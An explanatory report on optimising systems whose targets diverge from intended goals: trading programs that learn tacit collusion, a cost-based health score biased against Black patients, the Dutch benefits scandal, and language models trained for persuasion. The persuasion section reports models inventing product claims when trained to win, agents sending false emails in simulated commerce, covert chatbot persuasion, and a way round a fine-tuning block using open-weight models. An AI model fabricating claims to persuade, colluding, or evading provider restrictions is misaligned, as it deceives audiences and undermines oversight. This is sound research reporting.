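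Exchanges already had rules for stopping the whole market, but the 2010 crash did not trigger them. Since 2013, trading in all shares has stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. Share indices were 9 to 10% below their opening level at the lowest point of the 2010 crash, so this rule would probably have applied. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

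These rules limit how far prices can fall before people have time to react, but a company can still tie its sales to volume alone. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, expected the reforms to help but thought a different trigger could still cause another flash crash. Rules for American shares also do not cover currencies. The pound had a flash crash on 7 October 2016, which the Bank for International Settlements described as the latest in a series of such crashes in fast electronic markets.

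### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Trading pauses respond to sudden price moves, so they would not stop trading programs that kept prices slightly wrong all the time. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that programs can learn to do this in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, the same method that pricing programs had used to learn to keep prices high in simulated shops.

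In their market, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, and they profit by buying it when it is underpriced and selling it when it is overpriced. Suppose two of them know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each maximises its own profit, each buys 3.33 units, the price rises to 106.67 and each earns 11.1. If both hold back and buy only 2.5 units, the price rises to 105 and each earns 12.5. But if one buys 3.75 while the other holds back, the first earns 14.1 and the second 9.4. Holding back is therefore like keeping prices high in a shop, because it is profitable only if the rival does it too. When both traders hold back, the people who sell to them get a lower price for an asset worth 110, and the market price becomes a worse guide to the asset's value.

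Two Q-learning programs learned to trade less aggressively. When others did little random trading, the programs achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain from collusion and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level. Each program could see the previous period's price and used it to detect aggressive trading. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected outside orders. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect on average. After orders of 2.5% or more, both programs traded aggressively in the next period, to a similar degree whatever the order's size, and then eased off again. When the researchers hid past prices from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

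With a lot of random trading, past prices contained too little information for this to work, but the programs still earned more than the competitive profit because of a flaw in how they learned. If a program traded aggressively and random orders happened to move the price against it, it recorded a large loss and stopped using that strategy, so it never corrected its low estimate of the strategy's profit. A lucky gain had no such lasting effect, because the program kept using the strategy until its estimate came back down. Over time, the programs abandoned aggressive trading and all of them profited. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". Unlike the other kind of collusion, it became stronger as random trading increased.

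Regulators who test for collusion by checking whether programs punish each other would detect the kind that relies on punishment but miss the kind that doesn't, even though both make prices less accurate and leave other traders worse off. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it implies a secret agreement, and the researchers say there was none. An agreement would matter for whether the programs' owners have broken the law, but prices are less accurate with or without one.

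It is harder to say how likely this is in a real market. Like the simulated shops' programs, these programs learned slowly. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on a strategy, which at one period per millisecond is between one trading day and about eight years. But Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first. They add that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are increasingly using AI to trade. To do a study like the one of German petrol stations, researchers would need to know which trading firms use learning programs and when they started, and firms have little reason to tell their rivals.

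## Scoring people for medical care and for benefit fraud

Most patients and benefit claimants never learn the scores that hospitals and public agencies use to rank them. In the United States, a score meant to identify the sickest patients missed many sick Black patients because its designers had trained it to predict spending. In the Netherlands, a model used to find incorrect benefit applications was part of a scandal that brought down the government, although the law, the courts and officials probably did more damage than the model.

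### A health score that predicted spending

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so commercial software picks out candidates by giving each patient a risk score. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They also knew the tool's inputs and what it predicted, which outsiders can seldom find out about a commercial product.

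The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients whose predicted costs were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for extra care. The hospital asked doctors to consider extra care for other patients above the 55th percentile.

Sick people receive more care on average, but spending reflects the care people got, which may be less than they needed. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees a specialist regularly, and her care costs $9,000 a year. The other misses appointments because he struggles to get time off work and distrusts doctors, and his care costs $7,200. A program that predicted costs perfectly would give her the higher score, although his illnesses are probably less well controlled.

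The gap in this example is about the size of the real one. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap from earlier research, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients.

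A Black patient therefore tended to be sicker than a white patient with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. But the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked only those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

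To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. At the threshold for automatic selection, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working program would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year that a program would have to predict, and it only moved Black patients in and white patients out. The result still shows how far the score was from ranking people by illness. The study did not measure whether the patients who missed out became sicker as a result.

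### Training on something other than cost

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only the training target, which is the quantity that a program learns to predict. The table describes the patients each program scored above the 97th percentile.

| Training target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic illnesses |
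|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also made the program worse at finding expensive patients, so an insurer that mainly wanted to forecast its spending might prefer the original. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the extra care is partly meant to save money, but they point out that this care does not reduce costs overall and works mainly by preventing medical crises. The objective was misspecified if the hospital wanted to find the patients it could help most, but if it wanted to find the most expensive ones, the program worked as intended and the harm to Black patients was an externality.

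The gap between spending and need was in the insurance claims before anybody trained a program on them, and a program that predicted spending more accurately would have reproduced the gap more closely. This differs from the usual case of Goodhart's law, in which a correlation breaks down once people use it to control an outcome.

Doctors corrected the scores very little, although they had patients' records and made many of the final decisions. Of the patients who received the extra care, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have given 26.9%.

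In response to the criticism, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then helped it change the tool's prediction target from future cost to an index that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They and the manufacturer planned to include such improvements in a later version. The test is good evidence that a new target can fix most of the problem, but it is not evidence that the hospitals using such tools have switched.

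Later research has made this kind of fault easier to find and avoid. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) returns to the same case and argues that giving a program more information can make it worse if its target is a proxy. For example, patients who live far from a clinic may have lower medical spending but slightly worse health. Including distance would then make the program better at predicting cost but worse at ranking patients by illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method for comparing possible targets before anyone builds a full program, and reports that the method could identify the least biased of the three targets in the table from the records of 1,024 patients.

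In the United States, a 2024 federal rule on discrimination in health care requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to look for tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. But race was not among this program's inputs, so a hospital that checked for it would have missed the program's racial bias, which came from the target.

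### What the Dutch tax authority computed

The Dutch government refunds part of parents' childcare costs, from about a third for families with high incomes to 96% for some with low incomes. About 583,000 households received this benefit, according to a 2020 investigation by the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out later exactly how much each family was due, so even honest parents sometimes have to pay money back.

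In 2013 the tax authority began to use a "risk classification model" to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked, relying largely on the data protection authority's investigation. The developers compared past applications classified as correct with ones classified as incorrect, and chose several dozen risk factors based on the differences. An application earned points for each factor it met, and the total was its risk score. Part of the model could adjust itself as it processed more cases. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

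One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens got higher scores. Foreigners living legally and working or studying in the Netherlands had the same right to the benefit. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. This defence is weak, since the answer to the citizenship question changed the score.

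Amnesty International concludes that whoever designed or used the model assumed that foreigners were more likely to cheat. They may well have, but nationality could also have become a risk factor through the records of past checks. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. Officials check 100 Dutch applications and 300 foreign ones, and find 10 and 30 mistakes respectively. If the training data treat every unchecked application as correct, foreign parents appear to make mistakes three times as often (3% against 1%). A model trained on these data would send more foreign parents to be checked, and officials would find still more of their mistakes. Foreign parents would be treated unequally in either case, but if the factor came from the records, the prejudice would lie in officials' earlier choices about whom to check.

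The choice of training target matters here, as it did in the hospital. Recorded mistakes are an imperfect measure of actual mistakes, and even those are a poor measure of fraud. The tax authority described the model as a check for inaccuracy, not fraud, but a parent whom the model selected for a possible inaccuracy could end up with a fraud label.

### How a missing signature could ruin a family

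When the model selected a family, the tax authority immediately suspended its payments. An official then reviewed the application without any explanation of the high score, and could label the parent a fraudster for any error, however small. Officials asked parents for more evidence but often refused to tell them what was missing.

The tax authority could demand back everything it had paid if a signature was missing from a childcare contract, or if parents paid their own contribution late or incompletely. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,500 and a low-income family receives 96% of it, or €12,000. The parents should pay the remaining €500 but pay only €400, which leaves 0.8% of the total cost unpaid. A proportionate rule might reduce their benefit by 0.8% too, so they would owe about €100. Under the tax authority's rule, they owed the full €12,000. A high-income family that received one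 third of the cost would have owed about €4,200 for the same mistake, so poor families had to repay the most.

The way officials collected the debt made things worse. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, officials presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, so the parent could not pay in instalments. A family that had qualified for the highest refund because it earned so little therefore had to repay the €12,000 at once. Some families lost their homes, and many fell into debt or broke up.

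Amnesty International also reports that the tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. Recovering money was therefore also an objective, although people rather than a computer pursued it. An unjustified demand counted towards that objective as much as a justified one.

### The resignation and the state of compensation in 2026

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The public learned of the scandal in 2018, and in December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice). The entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

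The resignation came two months before a scheduled election. The scandal changed Dutch politics, but the party of Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won that election and he led the next government.

The government promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. In February 2026 it told the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, that it had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025 and that recipients had received €40,400 on average. In answers to the senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the ministry put the total at over €1.7 billion and said about 60% of recipients had received exactly the minimum.

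Many of these recipients may not have been victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven sources and internal messages. The government had recognised many parents as victims because the tax authority had apparently stopped their benefits without sending a letter, leaving them no chance to respond. But the tax authority had records of such letters, and according to NRC's sources, successive state secretaries blocked the use of these records because they feared accusations of treating parents unfairly again. The sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not victims. At €30,000 each, they would have received at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny the findings, but said it could not draw a well-founded conclusion without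 reassessing every file. The state secretary for finance (2026) told parliament in July that the reports had rightly raised questions.

Other parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. Nieuws.nl's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling many of these claims was completing about 300 a month, but would need to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Children may also have claims. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti questioned the government about the ruling on behalf of three parties in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

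### How much of the harm came from the model

The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and that responsibility was shared by the ministers and parliament, who made the law, and by the administrative courts. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had for years upheld the demand that parents repay everything. The inquiry found that the law had not strictly required full repayment, and the court abandoned its interpretation in October 2019. If it had done so earlier, parents with high risk scores would still have faced intrusive checks, but few would have been left with ruinous debts.

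The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), focused on nationality. In November 2021, following its investigation of the previous year, it fined the finance minister €2.75 million. The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that the regulator considered the tax authority's methods discriminatory and unlawful. These included keeping and using records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which the tax authority should have deleted in January 2014. The findings are strong evidence that the tax authority treated people unequally, but an investigation of data processing cannot establish how many families lost money as a result.

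Some of the discrimination did not involve the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials suspected the 232 families in the ombudsman's report because they distrusted the childminding agency the families used. The harsh approach to enforcement also dates from 2011, two years before the model. Amnesty International, the model's harshest critic, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal.

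An invented example helps separate the model's effect from the repayment rule's. Suppose officials check 1,000 families, and 100 of them have made a small mistake if the officials choose at random, compared with 300 if a model chooses. Each family with a mistake owes €12,000 under the strict rule or €100 under a proportionate one.

| Selection and rule | Families who owe money | Total owed |
|---|---|---|
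| Random checks, strict rule | 100 | €1,200,000 |
| Model, strict rule | 300 | €3,600,000 |
| Random checks, proportionate rule | 100 | €10,000 |
| Model, proportionate rule | 300 | €30,000 |

In this example, the model triples the number of families in debt, and the strict rule makes each debt 120 times as large. The two effects multiply, so blaming one does not excuse the other. A better model would not have prevented the scandal, because finding small mistakes more accurately would have ruined more families under the strict rule.

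Calculating the model's share of the harm would require knowing how many of the ruined families it selected, and how many of those families officials would have checked anyway. On the existing evidence, the model helped determine who came under suspicion and made foreigners more likely to be suspected. Law, courts and officials largely determined what happened to people once they were suspected. The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence that an optimising system brought down a government, and somewhat better evidence that a model can extend a bad policy to more people while obscuring the reasons for each decision.

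Goal divergence also explains only part of what happened. Ministers had wanted a tough approach to fraud, though presumably not to bankrupt parents over a missing signature, and the tax authority had asked for money to be recovered. After the advisory bodies and the ombudsman published their warnings, the government could no longer treat the results as an administrative accident.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

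The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults when it built Smart Check, a model to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported on the project in June 2025. The city consulted outside experts and a council representing welfare recipients, and it tested the model for bias before using it. The council opposed the project. Smart Check relied on 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit applications. It left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a good deal about ethnic background.

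Even with these left out, the model, which was trained on past investigations, wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens in tests. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others, and the gap between the groups shrank.

The city then tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project in November 2023 because it could not show that the system was either fairer or more effective than its staff, as it had hoped.

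Part of the reversal may have been chance, because a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in any one group. The developers had also balanced the model on people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied, so the correction may not have worked for this wider population.

Even with unlimited data, the city would have had to choose between different definitions of fairness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A have made a serious mistake, and 100 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, a model flags half of those with a mistake and 10% of those without one. Innocent people then have the same chance of being flagged in either group, which is roughly the kind of equality Amsterdam tested for. But the model flags 180 people in group A, of whom 80 are innocent, and 140 in group B, of whom 90 are innocent, so 44% of flags are wrong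 in group A and 64% in group B. When groups differ in how often they make mistakes, an imperfect model cannot equalise the share of mistakes it catches, the share of innocent people it flags and the share of its flags that are wrong all at once.

Amsterdam stopped after finding the fault during a pilot, whereas the tax authority carried on for years. Other Dutch agencies may have to reconsider their models. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*, NL Times' collection of its articles on the subject.

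## Language models trained to win sales, votes and attention

The hospital's risk score missed sick patients because its designers had trained it to predict spending. A company can similarly train a language model on any audience reaction it can count, such as purchases, clicks or donations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether this kind of training makes models less honest. They used language models as the audiences, so their results need to be compared with experiments on people. Those experiments show that people are fairly easy to persuade once they are in a conversation, but that it is hard to get them to start one.

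### Training on a simulated audience's choices

El and Zou trained two small models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

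During training, the model wrote two versions of each source text, reasoning privately before each. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people, each with a different written biography, who each commented on both versions and chose one.

El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning discards the losing version and trains the model to produce the winning one, along with the reasoning that preceded it. If 12 of 20 simulated customers prefer the pitch that calls a watch case "soft silicone", the model becomes more likely to write such pitches, whether or not the case is silicone. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict all 20 customers' comments, so it might learn that customers liked hearing about the material.

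In one real example, a model trained with text feedback described a case for a Garmin watch as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not have known that the claim was unsupported. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the training rewarded only winning.

El and Zou then tested each trained model against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement. After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of choices in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. These gains are small, and Qwen barely improved in sales.

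### How often the trained models made things up

GPT-4o compared each message with its source text and looked for five kinds of problem. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found one.

| Problem | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
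| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

In the most quoted result, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 189%, from 1.66% to 4.79%. One of these posts gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Disinformation in Llama's posts fell by 29% even though they won more often after training, so winning attention did not require more falsehood. Even after training, Qwen's posts contained disinformation less often than Llama's had before training.

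Some of the other percentages are based on very few messages. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 40% with text feedback, which is an increase from about 9 pitches to 13 if the model wrote one pitch for each test product.

The paper's abstract also combines figures from different models. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism for Qwen. The training that produced those harms raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points. The abstract's two sales figures are both for Llama, but come from different training methods.

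Whether populism belongs on the list is debatable. El and Zou include it because it oversimplifies issues and sets people against each other. But a candidate running against what one trained model called "the radical progressive left" may want exactly that language. The model would then be doing what the candidate intended, and any harm would fall on the public.

### Simulated voters and an automated judge

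El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by characteristics such as age, education and income. The models won by more than before, and populism and misrepresentation increased again, on average by 19% and 18% respectively. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect on election disinformation may therefore depend on how researchers describe the simulated voters, which would make it poor evidence about real voters.

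The automated judge, GPT-4o, was reasonably accurate on a small sample: El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each problem, and agreed with it on 88. But only ten messages per problem were clean, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 2%, and several rates in the table are below 2%. False alarms would distort the comparison before and after training only if their rate changed, for example because the trained models wrote in a style that set off more of them.

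El and Zou tested only Llama's sales pitches on people, not campaign statements or posts. Participants preferred the pitch from the model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 59%.

The test also does not show that people reward deception. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in 2.6% of this model's pitches. Even if those pitches had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 points to the model's win rate. Most of the six-point gain must have come from something else, perhaps better writing. The false claims seem more like a by-product of the training than the reason it worked.

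El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", but their experiment did not test for one. During training, each model competed only against its own drafts and went through the data once. Testing for a race would require repeatedly retraining two competing models in response to each other.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found that training for persuasion alone can lead to misaligned behaviour, and that safeguards can reduce it. Competition can have similar effects without such training. In a simulated market described in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI agents were misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims, though nobody had set the agents up to deceive. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes 14.8 percentage points more often when put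 under pressure to survive economically. A company that forbids training for persuasion may therefore still see some dishonest behaviour.

### Training on people's changes of mind

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained models on the reactions of real people. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with language models and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with a statement before and after the conversation.

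The researchers trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive of these conversations, a method similar to rejection fine-tuning. They used another 56,000 to build a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot using the reward model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

The table shows the effects of both methods on Llama models, along with two other comparisons from the study. All figures are in percentage points.

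| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 against that of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a large Llama model to invent facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The method closest to El and Zou's made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive. This may be because the conversations came from 13 models, including GPT-4o, so a weaker model could learn from a stronger one. El and Zou's models learned only from their own drafts.

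Using the reward model involved a modest trade-off, but it raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore turn a free model into a strongly persuasive one.

Accuracy seems to fall because persuasive models make more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. This fits the calculation for the sales pitches, where false claims could explain little of the gain. Even if false claims add little persuasion, a campaign that optimises for persuasion still produces them.

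### Models against debating champions

The evidence so far is against El and Zou's suggestion that real audiences might discourage fabrication because they know things the simulated customers did not. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people after a conversation whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

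In these experiments, British participants typed messages about one of ten policy issues to either a person or a language model. The researchers told the models to argue with information but had not trained them to persuade. The models shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had researched the issues in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

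Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The models replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and performed only as well as debaters who had practised against them. The gap might be smaller in spoken debate, where models could not deliver their replies so quickly.

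The models also persuaded people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a canvasser who had worked for the charity's former fundraising firm raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to a model raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

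### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these people had agreed to talk with someone who would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues for a political view during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters in three American states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

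In one group, the chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end, users in one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these shifts would correspond to about 1 percentage point of the vote for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could be zero.

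The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more opportunities. This rarity explains only part of the difference in effect. Among people who encountered the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open ones.

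Timing probably exaggerates the gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas many people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 among people for whom there had been an opportunity to present an argument in the final 24 hours. People chose their own topics, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with how quickly effects faded in the British experiments.

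Making the covert chatbot more forceful would have drawbacks, since its users already rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs and were less willing to keep using it. But Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a chatbot to persuade, and nobody has tested a covert chatbot trained this way on people over several weeks.

### From a conversation to an election result

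A campaign's message has to reach people and then convince them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) takes both steps into account in comparing the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning. Most experiments pay participants, so the message is sure to reach them. One such experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that seven leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But an advertisement can reach people who would never agree to discuss politics with a chatbot.

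Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026 suggests that few voters will respond to a campaign chatbot. A group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot made by the company Convos to text more than 1.1 million voters the group had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 responded, or about 1%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

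If each of those 10,000 conversations had been as effective as the open one about basic income, they would have persuaded 2,100 people by the end of the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, which would leave roughly 840 votes. Even this is probably too high. People who answer a campaign's texts may already support it, and opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about an unfamiliar policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her on a rating scale. Taylor won easily, so 840 votes would not have changed the result.

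If a third of an electorate of ten million used the same chatbot, and it covertly shifted their vote by 1 point, it would move about 33,000 votes, far more than the texting campaign could expect. The company running the chatbot would have this power, but a campaign would not. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, though, and comes from an issue that Velez and colleagues chose because opinions on it should be easy to move. They expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Users also seldom raise the subject. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Outside auditors could also detect a slant by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions, because every argument appears in its answers.

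None of these experiments exposed people to a rival chatbot arguing the other side, as a real election would. If two equally persuasive chatbots reached the same voters, their effects on the vote might roughly cancel, but the false claims of both would still circulate. Each campaign would still have a reason to use one, because stopping alone would give its opponent an advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) add that if both sides depend on the same few models, influence could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for.

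### Who trains on this feedback in 2026

Public accounts of campaign chatbots describe a simpler method than the one in El and Zou's experiment. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos builds its models from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone trains the models on which answers persuade people.

Some feedback reaches campaigns through their staff. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, reported that texting bots collect voters' concerns and that campaigns use those concerns to shape later messages. Clients of the texting-bot companies prefer not to publicise what they do, so a campaign could be training models without outsiders knowing.

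Ballots are secret, so a campaign that wanted to train a model on votes would have to use a proxy, such as donations, stated support or conversation length. One supplier told Javaid that some people talk to its bots "for hours", and a model trained on conversation length might only get better at entertaining the party's most devoted supporters.

OpenAI blocked El and Zou when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on election material, but it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media material. A campaign can avoid the block by using a model with downloadable weights, as El and Zou did in their main experiment.

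Sellers already train language models on people's real reactions to advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes a Meta model that rewrites advertisers' text. Meta built a reward model from past advertisements that differed only in wording, then trained the language model to write text that the reward model predicted would get more clicks. In a ten-week randomised test in 2024 with about 35,000 advertisers, roughly 3.3% of views led to a click with this model, compared with 3.1% for a model trained to imitate selected examples.

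Other advertising systems have followed. *RELATE* (2026) trains a model on a mixture of quality, variety and the rate at which viewers take an action such as buying. *Interactor* (2026) describes a model for search advertisements that has handled the main traffic of one company's system since late May 2026. In a test of more than 140,000 advertisers, it raised advertising revenue by 0.74%, and human reviewers gave its text the top quality grade more often than before.

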